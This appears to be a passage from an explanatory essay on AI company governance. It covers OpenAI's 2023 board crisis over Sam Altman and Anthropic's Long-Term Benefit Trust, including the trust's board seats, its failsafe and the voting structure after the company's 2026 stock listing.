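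The capped-profit partnership had helped create this alliance between employees and investors by paying employees partly in stakes whose value rose and fell with that of the investors' stakes. If a board decision threatened the company's value, both groups stood to lose money, and the employees could stop work in response.

Employees probably had motives besides money for joining the revolt. Many admired Altman, and the board had given them little reason to accept his removal. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity. He said he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

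### What the directors had heard about Altman

Much of what the public now knows about the board's reasons comes from Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable mission. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI.

Before the firing, the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence to support his complaints. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever used self-deleting email and kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear."

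Toner testified that a pattern of behavior, rather than any single event, led to the firing, citing Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight." McCauley gave similar reasons in a video deposition covered by The Mendocino Voice (2026). She said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," and had heard that other people at the company were copying his dishonesty. She was also worried because the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

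Zilis, a director when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had not communicated with it before the release. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness. Murati, who had no such connection to Musk, testified that Altman was sometimes deceptive and told different people opposite things.

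This testimony shows that the directors had lost trust in Altman and that two senior executives had given them reasons to, but it does not prove that every accusation was true. Altman denied being dishonest and told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

### What is still in dispute

The memo contained serious accusations that Sutskever had not checked. One was that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. He did not ask Lightcap about it, and said it had not occurred to him to speak to the people named in the memo. He still believed secondhand knowledge could be useful, but had learned that it was "an invitation for further investigation."

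Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Musk's lawyer argued that OpenAI released the model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review. Sutskever had included the episode in his memo, but admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed the review. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, told the jury that if the accusation was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe.

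Accounts also differ on how much safety mattered in the board's decision. In December 2023 two new directors, Taylor and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. It interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the decision resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Fried and Reiter, relying mainly on press reports from the time, believe that fears about safety were at least part of the motive.

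These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. The directors could worry about Altman's candor without thinking that a particular product was dangerous, because they could not supervise safety if they could not believe what he told them. McCauley's testimony suggests that she saw the problem this way.

WilmerHale concluded that the November announcement had accurately described the board's reasons and that the firing was within the board's broad discretion. But it also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without giving him a chance to respond. Because Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, they had an interest in a finding that he could stay. OpenAI never released the full report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman Rejoins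 OpenAI Board of Directors*, 2024), so outsiders cannot compare the summary with the evidence.

### Did the structure fail?

The nonprofit did not control OpenAI in the sense of being able to make its decision last. The directors reversed the decision because they expected to lose the company's staff to Microsoft, not because a court or investor overruled them. Toner and McCauley later wrote in The Economist, as quoted by TIME, that self-regulation by AI companies would prove "unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives." Their experience is good evidence for that view, although the directors won some concessions. D'Angelo kept his seat despite the employees' demand that the whole board resign, Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and OpenAI agreed to an independent review.

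On a more favorable view, the structure worked as designed and the directors handled the firing badly. Murati had pressed them for a fuller justification. Nadella said he could not get a clear answer either, and called the episode "amateur city." Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. A board that had prepared a detailed explanation and found a successor the staff would accept might have succeeded.

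But a better explanation would probably not have been enough. Murati had supplied most of the evidence and Sutskever had written the memo, so they already knew the case against Altman as well as anyone. Both still signed the letter demanding his return and gave the company's possible collapse as a reason for wanting him back. The directors would also have needed a way to keep OpenAI running without him. Planning for that meant telling more people, and Sutskever feared that Altman would then find out and stop them.

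Fried and Reiter argue that the power itself was dangerous. In their account, the directors nearly wiped out the investors and damaged their own cause, because Altman stayed, most of the old board left, and researchers known for caution eventually quit to start competing companies. They doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused such a crisis.

Investors faced a real danger, but it passed. Altman told staff afterward that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers, and by May 2026 the company's valuation had risen about tenfold, to $852 billion.

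The firing did not achieve what the directors wanted, but the evidence that it made OpenAI less safe is only circumstantial. Jan Leike, who helped lead safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for advanced AI, testified that OpenAI closed her team at the end of that year. However, she had seen the company become more commercial over several years, so the trend may have started before the firing. Sutskever said he left because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company.

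Taking away the board's power to dismiss the chief executive would also have left OpenAI's directors able to do very little about an executive they no longer believed. Schizer testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's main responsibilities, and that the board may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission.

### The new board and its rules

Taylor became chairman of a three-member board with Summers and D'Angelo. OpenAI also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat, which Microsoft gave up in July 2024. GeekWire reports that in the days after the firing, Altman had exchanged messages about possible directors with executives at Microsoft, an investor that had no vote on the board.

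OpenAI (2024) announced on March 8 that Altman was rejoining the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. The new directors had much more experience running large organizations than the directors who had left. Campbell testified that she was concerned the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked "the same kind of safety experience."

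The board also adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and several new committees, including one on mission and strategy. The hotline could help future directors learn about problems without relying on a secret memo. None of these changes reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers or the employees' financial interest in keeping investors happy.

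## Anthropic as a private public benefit corporation with a trust, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written most of the Charter. After OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He said it could not, TIME reported in May 2024. The people responsible for protecting OpenAI's mission sat on its board and could dismiss the chief executive themselves. Anthropic gives that responsibility to outside trustees who elect directors, and a large enough majority of stockholders can change or end the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

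Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation (PBC) since its founding in 2021. Its first charter committed it to developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity." Willison (2026) compared the filings and found that later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead. Israel described PBC status to TIME as "a flexibility, not a mandate."

### How the lawyers designed the trust

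PBC status leaves investors free to choose the directors, so Anthropic's 2021 investment documents provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee that was due to elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company and its lawyers looked for flaws in the design and turned the committee into the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which Anthropic announced in September 2023.

Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees mismanage it. Delaware also permits purpose trusts, which exist to achieve an aim and need no beneficiaries. Anthropic's trust has the same aim as the company, so the trustees must also balance the mission, stockholders' returns and the interests of people the company affects. Fried and Reiter point out that the trustees could always choose to put investors first. Because the trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, the trust agreement gives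 the right to enforce it to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but not to members of the public.

The trust elects directors through its Class T stock, which pays no dividends and would receive nothing if the company were wound up. As far as Fried and Reiter can tell, the trust can also remove those directors at any time without giving a reason. Anthropic cannot change the size of the board without the trust's consent, unless it is adding seats and the trust elects at least half of the new ones. That exception can't cost the trust its majority, since three seats of five would become at least four of seven, then at least five of nine.

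Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Morley and colleagues, who designed the trust, compare this to how a nonprofit hospital's directors choose new directors. They say the short terms make trustees answer regularly to their peers, but the terms don't make trustees answer to anyone else.

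### From one seat to a majority

The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors. It was to gain more seats by fixed dates, or sooner if Anthropic raised enough money.

| Trust's share of the board | Latest date | Funding milestone | Right due | Trust reached this share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | – | – | 2023 | May 2024 |
| Two of five | May 2026 | $5 billion | July 2024 | May 2025 |
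| Majority | May 2027 | $6 billion | November 2024 | April 2026 |

Anthropic had passed both funding milestones by May 2024, so the trust gained its rights about two years before the latest dates, but it was slow to use them. It elected its first director, Jay Kreps of the data company Confluent, in May 2024, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later. Anthropic then enlarged the board to seven seats, four of them for the trust. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, joined in February 2026, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April. According to Anthropic, Narasimhan's appointment gave trust-appointed directors a majority. This came 17 months after the trust became entitled to a majority, but within the four years Anthropic had promised in 2023.

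The trust's majority lasted less than two months. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, noted that the seat was still empty in late October. The trust therefore had three of the six sitting directors. Under the charter, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest, so Amodei and the other two directors could have outvoted the trust's three directors. Only the trust could fill the empty seat, so it could have restored its majority whenever it found a candidate.

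Outsiders also disagree about which directors the trust chose. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, as a trust appointee and Liddell as the choice of common stockholders. The LessWrong post lists the reverse, based on a process of elimination. When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it did not say who had elected him. If Fried and Reiter are right, the trust-appointed board majority in April 2026 included one of the executives it was supposed to help supervise.

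### Who the trustees are

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | September 2023 | – |
| Jason Matheny | Security and policy research | September 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | September 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | International development | September 2023 | By January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Charity management | September 2023 | By January 2026 |
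| Richard Fontaine | National security | June 2025 | – |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics and central banking | July 2026 | – |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysics | October 2026 | – |

The trust has not had its full five trustees since December 2023. For more than a year, from Christiano's departure until Fontaine's appointment, it had only three. This may help explain why it was slow to elect directors, but the trustees were also responsible for filling their own vacancies.

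Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a stock market listing, describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The first group of trustees fitted that description well. Of the four trustees in office when Anthropic filed in October 2026, none had made a career in AI safety research. Stubbs has scientific training and has written about making AI-assisted research reproducible, and Fontaine runs a think tank that studies national security. The trustees could ask safety researchers for advice, but they would find it harder to judge technical claims themselves than Christiano would have.

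Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) stated when Bernanke joined. Fried and Reiter understand that the company gives the trust a modest amount for its expenses, but they give no figure. Without equity, trustees don't gain directly when Anthropic's share price rises, unlike the OpenAI employees who campaigned for Altman's return, but they may still hope to work for the company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Cuéllar left the trust after about seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he favored the company as a trustee, but a waiting period before trustees could take such jobs would have removed any doubt about whether he did.

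### What the trustees can learn and what they can stop

An agreement with Anthropic lets trustees request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. The trustees' right is much stronger than the one DeepMind's health panel had, but they have to know enough to ask the right questions, and the published descriptions don't explain who would settle a dispute over a refusal.

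The charter also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain major actions, five days according to Fried and Reiter. According to the LessWrong post, these actions include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Fried and Reiter, who read the charter, found that it gives the trust no general veto, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. Without a veto, the trustees would have to use the five days to persuade directors to vote against the action, or to replace those they had elected.

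In the version of the charter that Fried and Reiter examined, some decisions, listed in a private agreement with investors, could require approval from either the director elected by preferred stockholders or 61 percent of the board. A trust majority of three directors out of five (60 percent) or four out of seven (57 percent) would be just too small to approve these decisions alone. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic had dropped this rule from the charter by October 2026, but the private agreement probably still gave the preferred stockholders' director some special powers.

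The trust advises on safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company tests its models and what safeguards they need. Under the 2024 version, the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust. When executives decide that a powerful model is safe enough to release, they inform the board and the trust before releasing it. The trustees can object, but they cannot veto a policy change or a release.

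In 2023 Anthropic said it expected the trust to focus on long-range issues and extreme events, and to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy. For instance, the trust could make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. A trust that chooses directors can do this over several years, but it is much less useful in a disagreement about a model due out next week. Anthropic did not design the trust to supervise individual releases.

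### The failsafe

Trustees and stockholders can change the trust by agreement. Until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, trustees and directors could also do so by agreement. The failsafe also lets a supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers even if every trustee objects. Anthropic said it included the failsafe because the structure was an experiment and few such designs are right the first time. It said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, because the company would have more experience by then and the stakes would be higher.

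The 2023 announcement did not give the voting thresholds for changing the trust. They became public in 2024, when a LessWrong contributor obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of that post, changing the trust before November 2025 required 75 percent of the voting power, excluding the trust's own stock and non-voting preferred stock. An alternative route relied on majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock, so founders and investors acting together might have been able to change the trust with less than 75 percent of all votes.

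The later threshold is harder to establish. Fried and Reiter, who read a 2026 version of the charter, call the supermajority "unspecified." The LessWrong post from October 2026 reports no provision in the latest charter that would let stockholders override the trust, and concludes that the rule must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by then.

The exact number matters because the founders might be able to block a change. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they hold nearly identical stakes. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, seven stakes of $14 billion come to about 10 percent of the stock. The other figures in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

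| Holders | Share of all stock | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | 10% | 14% |
| Employees and other small holders | 20% | 29% |
| Investors with votes | 40% | 57% |
| Business partners without votes | 30% | None |

If the threshold were two-thirds, the investors would need only about a third of the employees and small holders. At 75 percent they would need a little over 60 percent of that group, and the founders still could not stop the change. At 85 percent they would need nearly everyone except the founders. At 90 percent the founders alone could block any change, so investors could not use the failsafe against a trust that the founders supported.

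The founders' position also weakens as Anthropic sells new stock. In February 2026 each of the seven founders held a little under 2 percent of the company, or about 13 percent in total. A rising threshold can offset this dilution, but outsiders could not check whether it did.

Fried and Reiter believe that stockholders would be unlikely to use the failsafe when humanity was in danger, partly for fear of public criticism and government intervention. They also expect the failsafe to deter trustees and directors mainly from acting unreasonably. But stockholders would have to judge the danger before it had caused any harm. An expensive delay to a model could look unreasonable to them even if the directors were right, and directors who expected that reaction might choose a shorter delay.

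### Amazon and Google as investors and suppliers

By May 2024 Amazon and Google had together invested about $6 billion in Anthropic, and each owned less than 15 percent, according to TIME. Israel said neither company held voting shares, so they could not elect directors and their stock would not count toward the supermajority needed to change the trust. The same was true of stock that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought before it collapsed.

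Google and Amazon increased their investments but still had no seats on the board. Nolan (2026) valued Google's stake at about $135 billion in June 2026, or 14 percent of Anthropic. Google had committed up to $40 billion more that April, with $10 billion available immediately and the rest dependent on milestones. Amazon held preferred stock and notes convertible into stock on undisclosed terms. Microsoft and Nvidia had also agreed in late 2025 to invest up to $5 billion and $10 billion respectively.

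Amodei told TIME that these deals were "worlds apart" from Microsoft's profit-sharing arrangement with OpenAI. That fairly described the legal terms, but Anthropic depends heavily on Amazon and Google because it trains and runs its models largely on their chips and sells access to the models through their cloud services. Even without a vote, both companies can bargain over prices, delivery dates and the terms of their next investment, as Microsoft can at OpenAI. Google's milestones could also discourage delay if they depend on sales or growth, but Nolan does not say what they are.

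Anthropic has more bargaining power than OpenAI had in 2023, when it relied on Microsoft alone. If Amazon made unwelcome demands, Anthropic could move some of its work to Google or Microsoft, although moving would take time and all three sell competing AI products.

The size of Anthropic's computing contracts may matter more than who the suppliers are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. Trust-appointed directors who wanted to hold back a lucrative model would have to consider how the company would pay for those commitments.

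### Was the trust too weak?

The LessWrong contributor who obtained the charter had earlier written a post titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. After reading the charter, the contributor still had those concerns in some form, but had found nothing worse and counted that as a small point in Anthropic's favor. The later LessWrong post also raised the problem that the charter refers to a private voting agreement, which might restrict whom the trust can elect. Without seeing that agreement and the trust agreement, outsiders could not tell how freely the trustees could use their main power.

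Mowshowitz makes a different criticism, that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trust's choices support this view, since Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan had all run large companies and none was a specialist in AI safety. Anthropic answered, in Narasimhan's case, that he had spent years bringing new medicines to market in a heavily regulated industry. That experience is relevant to deciding how much testing a powerful product needs, but it does not replace knowledge of how AI models fail.

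Anthropic and its advisers never presented the trust as a proven solution. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who advised the company on an early version, told TIME that "even the best designs in the world sometimes don't work." Anthropic argued that a young company works best with few people involved in its decisions, and that outside checks become more important as its effects on society grow. This is a reasonable defense of a gradual schedule, but it doesn't explain why the trust left seats empty after it had the right to fill them.

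Israel's assurance to investors also depended on limits that critics dislike. He said directors elected by the trust still owe duties to stockholders, so they probably could not act as drastically as OpenAI's board had. TIME concluded that those directors would face much the same incentives as the rest of the board. Israel's assurance was less certain after April 2026, because four trust-appointed directors might have been able to dismiss Amodei by a simple majority. That depended partly on whether dismissing him was on the unpublished list of decisions that needed 61 percent.

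The trust had no public conflict with Anthropic's management before the company filed for its listing. Fried and Reiter offer several possible explanations, including the company's youth, the people involved, the trustees' limited powers and the deterrent effect of the failsafe, and say they do not know which is right. The trustees may also have changed decisions in private, but Anthropic has not published a record of their advice.

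## Anthropic's control structure after its stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust kept its right to elect most of the board, but the company's seven founders, who own about a tenth of the stock, gained a majority of the votes on almost everything else that stockholders decide. The founders are also likely to have a say in who fills one of the trust's four board seats. That may matter more than their votes, because the director in that seat can cast the deciding vote when the board is split.

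Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that investors had paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, more than SpaceX had raised in June. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company had asked existing stockholders in September to approve the founders' new powers.

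### Five classes of stock

The registration statement that Anthropic filed on October 26 describes "a novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
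| T | The trust (one share) | Elects the directors who form a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company that the founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Anthropic's Class N shares cannot elect directors, unlike OpenAI's Class N. They generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake to unaffiliated buyers, they would therefore get votes that Amazon did not have. Those votes would dilute the voting power of other Class A holders without changing the power of the Class F share.

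### How one share outvotes billions

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. It always casts however many votes are needed to reach 50.1 percent of the total. If Class A has A votes and Class F has F votes, then:

F ÷ (A + F) = 0.501, so F = (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × A, or about 1.004 × A.

For every 1,000 votes that Class A holders have, the founders' share has about 1,004.

The number of Class A shares can be estimated from other holdings. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, about 5 percent of the company according to Lichtenberg. That implies about 17 billion shares in all, or somewhat more if Anthropic calculated the 5 percent before issuing new stock for the listing. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO*, citing the final prospectus, that Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the stock and Google 13.4 percent, all of it Class N. Subtracting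 these three stakes leaves roughly 11 billion Class A shares, so the single Class F share would cast a little over 11 billion votes.

If Anthropic later sold 2 billion more Class A shares, Class A would have 13 billion votes, and Class F would automatically rise to about 13.05 billion, still 50.1 percent of the total. An investor with 110 million Class A shares would drop from 0.50 to 0.42 percent of the vote. All other Class A holdings, including the founders', would be diluted in the same way.

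Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the seven founders own 1.68 billion, or about 15 percent of the class. These shares add 7 to 8 percentage points to the 50.1 percent, so the founders would have about 57 or 58 percent of the general vote if they all voted together. Investors who bought stock in the offering have around 5 percent. According to the registration statement, they generally cannot affect the result of a stockholder vote, "regardless of how they vote."

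Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic stock. Even if all the recipients voted against them, the founders would still have almost 52 percent of the votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that two irrevocable proxies filed with the registration statement give Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the votes of two charitable stockholders.

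Separating the founders' control from their wealth may benefit safety. A founder who had given away most of her stock would gain less from rushing a profitable model to market and lose less by voting for caution. She would also lose less from a bad commercial decision, which gives public investors reason to dislike the separation.

### When founders disagree or leave

The founders' company has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four can control its vote, as *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes. Benjamin Mann, whom the prospectus describes as "often referred to as a co-founder," is not a member.

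If the members can't agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 70 percent of Class A votes favored a proposal, so would 70 percent of Class F votes. A divided group of founders would leave the decision to Class A holders, although the founders could still vote their own 15 percent of that class. Seven members can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains, but six could split three to three.

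*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the rule as requiring a majority of the continuing founders, so fewer people are needed to control the vote as founders leave. If only three remained, two of them, such as the Amodei siblings, could cast 50.1 percent of the votes.

Class F ends after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain at the company. It therefore can't pass to the founders' heirs indefinitely, as Musk's extra votes at SpaceX could. But it has no fixed end date and could last for decades, so it would not meet the seven-year limit that the Council of Institutional Investors had proposed for SpaceX.

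### The board, seat by seat

Anthropic's board has seven seats. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, sets out who controls each of them.

| Seats | Who chooses the director | Does anyone else have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust, through Class T | No |
| Three | Stockholders in the general vote, which the founders can decide | No |
| One | The trust nominates a candidate | Yes, the board's nominating committee |

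The registration statement says that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the directors who make up the majority. The exception is the seventh seat, where the trust cannot elect or remove a director without the consent of the nominating committee. Ortutay reports that the founders are expected to control that committee.

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to select or recommend a company's board candidates. Anthropic can leave this to a committee that the founders control because, like SpaceX, it counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules.

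Outside investors lost the one board seat they had the right to fill. According to loops, preferred stockholders elected Yasmin Razavi before the listing, and common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. The general vote now decides all three seats, so the founders can fill them without anyone else's votes.

The founders have less influence over who becomes a trustee. Zinner reports that the existing trustees still appoint new ones and only have to give the nominating committee advance notice. Trustees can renew their one-year terms without limit. One of the five trustee positions was still vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus.

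### If the founders and the trust disagreed

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asks who could refuse when commercial interests conflict with the mission. The answer depends on the decision. The table assumes that the founders vote together and that each side has the votes of the three directors it chooses.

| Decision | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Choosing the three directors elected in the general vote | The founders win |
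| Choosing the trust's own three directors | The trust wins |
| Choosing the seventh director | The two sides compromise, or the seat stays empty |
| Dismissing the chief executive or stopping a release | The seventh director decides |
| Selling the company or changing its charter | The founders can block it; the trust's directors need the seventh director to block it |

The founders have the advantage on most decisions about models, because they include the chief executive and the president. A release that management has approved goes ahead unless the board blocks it. The trust's three directors would need a fourth vote to stop it, and the trust could not threaten to replace the seventh director for refusing. Popular AI notes that the registration statement denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

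An empty seventh seat could also help the founders. If Anthropic kept the rule that lets the chief executive break ties, the committee could withhold its consent, leaving the board split three to three and Amodei with the deciding vote. The trust therefore has good reason to find a candidate whom the founders would struggle to reject.

The trust may have a way around the nominating committee. A Delaware board ordinarily appoints committee members by majority vote. If the seventh director sided with the trust's three directors even once, the four might be able to put their own people on the committee, unless Anthropic's charter or bylaws protect its membership.

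Brian Israel's assurance to investors that Anthropic could not repeat OpenAI's crisis became more convincing after the listing. In April 2026, four trust-appointed directors might have been able to dismiss Amodei. Now the trust needs the founders' cooperation to choose the fourth. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ortutay that if the trustees disagree with directors, they will have to go to the effort of removing them and "may not be able to remove a majority." The trust can freely remove only three directors, one short of a majority.

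The founders also need the board's support to change these rules, because Delaware law requires the board to propose a charter amendment or a merger before stockholders vote on it. Anthropic could ordinarily give up its status as a public benefit corporation with a majority of the voting stock. Class F alone carries that majority, but four directors would first have to propose the change. Delaware law also gives each class of stock a separate vote on a charter amendment that would harm its special rights. As the only holder of Class T, the trust could therefore normally block an amendment that took away its board seats.

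### What became of the failsafe

The trust's right to refuse a charter amendment would not protect the trust if stockholders could still use the failsafe to change it. Morley and colleagues described the failsafe as a protection for stockholders' interests. Fortune (2026) called it a "kill switch" in June, when investors could still have supplied most of the votes.

The power to override the trust still exists after the listing, but public investors can no longer use it alone. Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees presumably take part through their Class E shares, since they can vote those shares only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections.

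Under any failsafe that counted votes in the usual way, public investors could not remove the trust while the founders supported it. Class F has 50.1 percent of the general vote, so no majority, let alone a supermajority, is possible without it. If the founders turned against the trust, they would still need the employees' votes, on Mowshowitz's reading, but not those of the investors who bought $93.5 billion of stock.

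Fried and Reiter had expected the failsafe to deter trustees from acting unreasonably toward investors. After the listing, it mainly gives them a reason to keep the confidence of the founders and staff. This may improve safety, since the people who work on the models probably understand the risks better than fund managers do. But the founders are the executives whom the trust helps to supervise, and many employees own stock that would fall if the trust's directors held back a lucrative model.

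OpenAI's employees had no vote in November 2023, but they forced the board to give way by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have a vote on the trust's future, so they can oppose or defend it without resigning. Rijo reports that they lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor. A researcher who left for a rival because she thought Anthropic had become reckless would therefore lose her vote.

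The listing also made the rules easier to examine. In early October, loops urged Anthropic to publish the private agreements behind the trust. Later that month, three years after announcing the trust, the company filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its registration statement. It blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including prices and revenue targets.

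### Suing with $2 million of stock

Class A holders can't outvote the founders, but the listing made it far easier for them to sue over the directors' balancing duty. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporate law, the stake they need in order to sue fell from 2 percent of the company to $2 million worth of stock.

At $83 a share and with about 17 billion shares, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.4 trillion.

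| Threshold | Shares needed | Cost at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the company | About 340 million | About $28 billion |
| $2 million of stock | 24,097 | $2 million |

The listing therefore made the threshold about 14,000 times smaller. A group of 241 people could meet it with 100 shares each, at a cost of about $8,300 per person. The number of shares required depends on the market price on the day the group files. Zinner reports that the stock closed at $88.91 on November 20, and at that price the group would need 22,495 shares in total.

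While Anthropic was private, Amazon and Google could each have met the 2 percent threshold, because it is based on shares, not votes. No founder could have met it alone with 240 million shares. The trust can't meet either threshold with its single Class T share, which has no economic value, so it has to rely on electing directors.

Anthropic's charter can restrict these suits only to a limited extent. Delaware law lets a company require that claims about its internal affairs be brought in Delaware's courts, but not bar stockholders from suing there or make an unsuccessful plaintiff pay the company's legal fees. Texas law let SpaceX restrict such suits much more.

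Investors would still find it difficult to win a lawsuit because the *Drakes Landing* ruling leaves directors so much freedom. Investors who think Anthropic is too cautious also have the same right to sue as those who think it is reckless.

A smaller but perhaps more useful benefit is that anyone can now become a stockholder by buying one share, so the public benefit statement that Anthropic must give its stockholders every two years will in effect be public. Investors who think the prospectus misled them about safety can also sue under federal securities law, which requires no minimum shareholding.

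### Where the money goes

Anthropic has no cap on profits, and Class A and Class N holders share them in proportion to their stock. The main exception to private ownership is the Public Benefit Fund, whose 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. These are Class N shares, which give the fund no say in who runs the company, so it can benefit the public by giving money away but not by making Anthropic more careful.

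The founders' pledges are larger, at 80 percent of their combined stock, which was worth about $112 billion at the same price. The amount they give depends on whether they keep their promises and on the share price when they do.

The suppliers that own Anthropic's stock have more influence through contracts than through their shares. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Such terms could make Anthropic reluctant to delay a product, since it might lose funding from Google as well as revenue from customers. The listing reduced this pressure. According to Zinner, Google bought about $10 billion of stock, which counted toward its earlier commitment and left only $10 billion of conditional funding. The chipmaker AMD also paid $2.5 billion upfront, which Anthropic would otherwise have received only as it installed AMD's chips.

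Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from selling stock, after fees. It owed $70.7 billion under its contracts in the 12 months after September 2026, so it could probably afford to postpone one model by several months. But its total commitments over a longer period had reached about $900 billion, which it can meet only if revenue keeps growing or investors keep providing money.

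### Do the founders strengthen the trust or weaken it?

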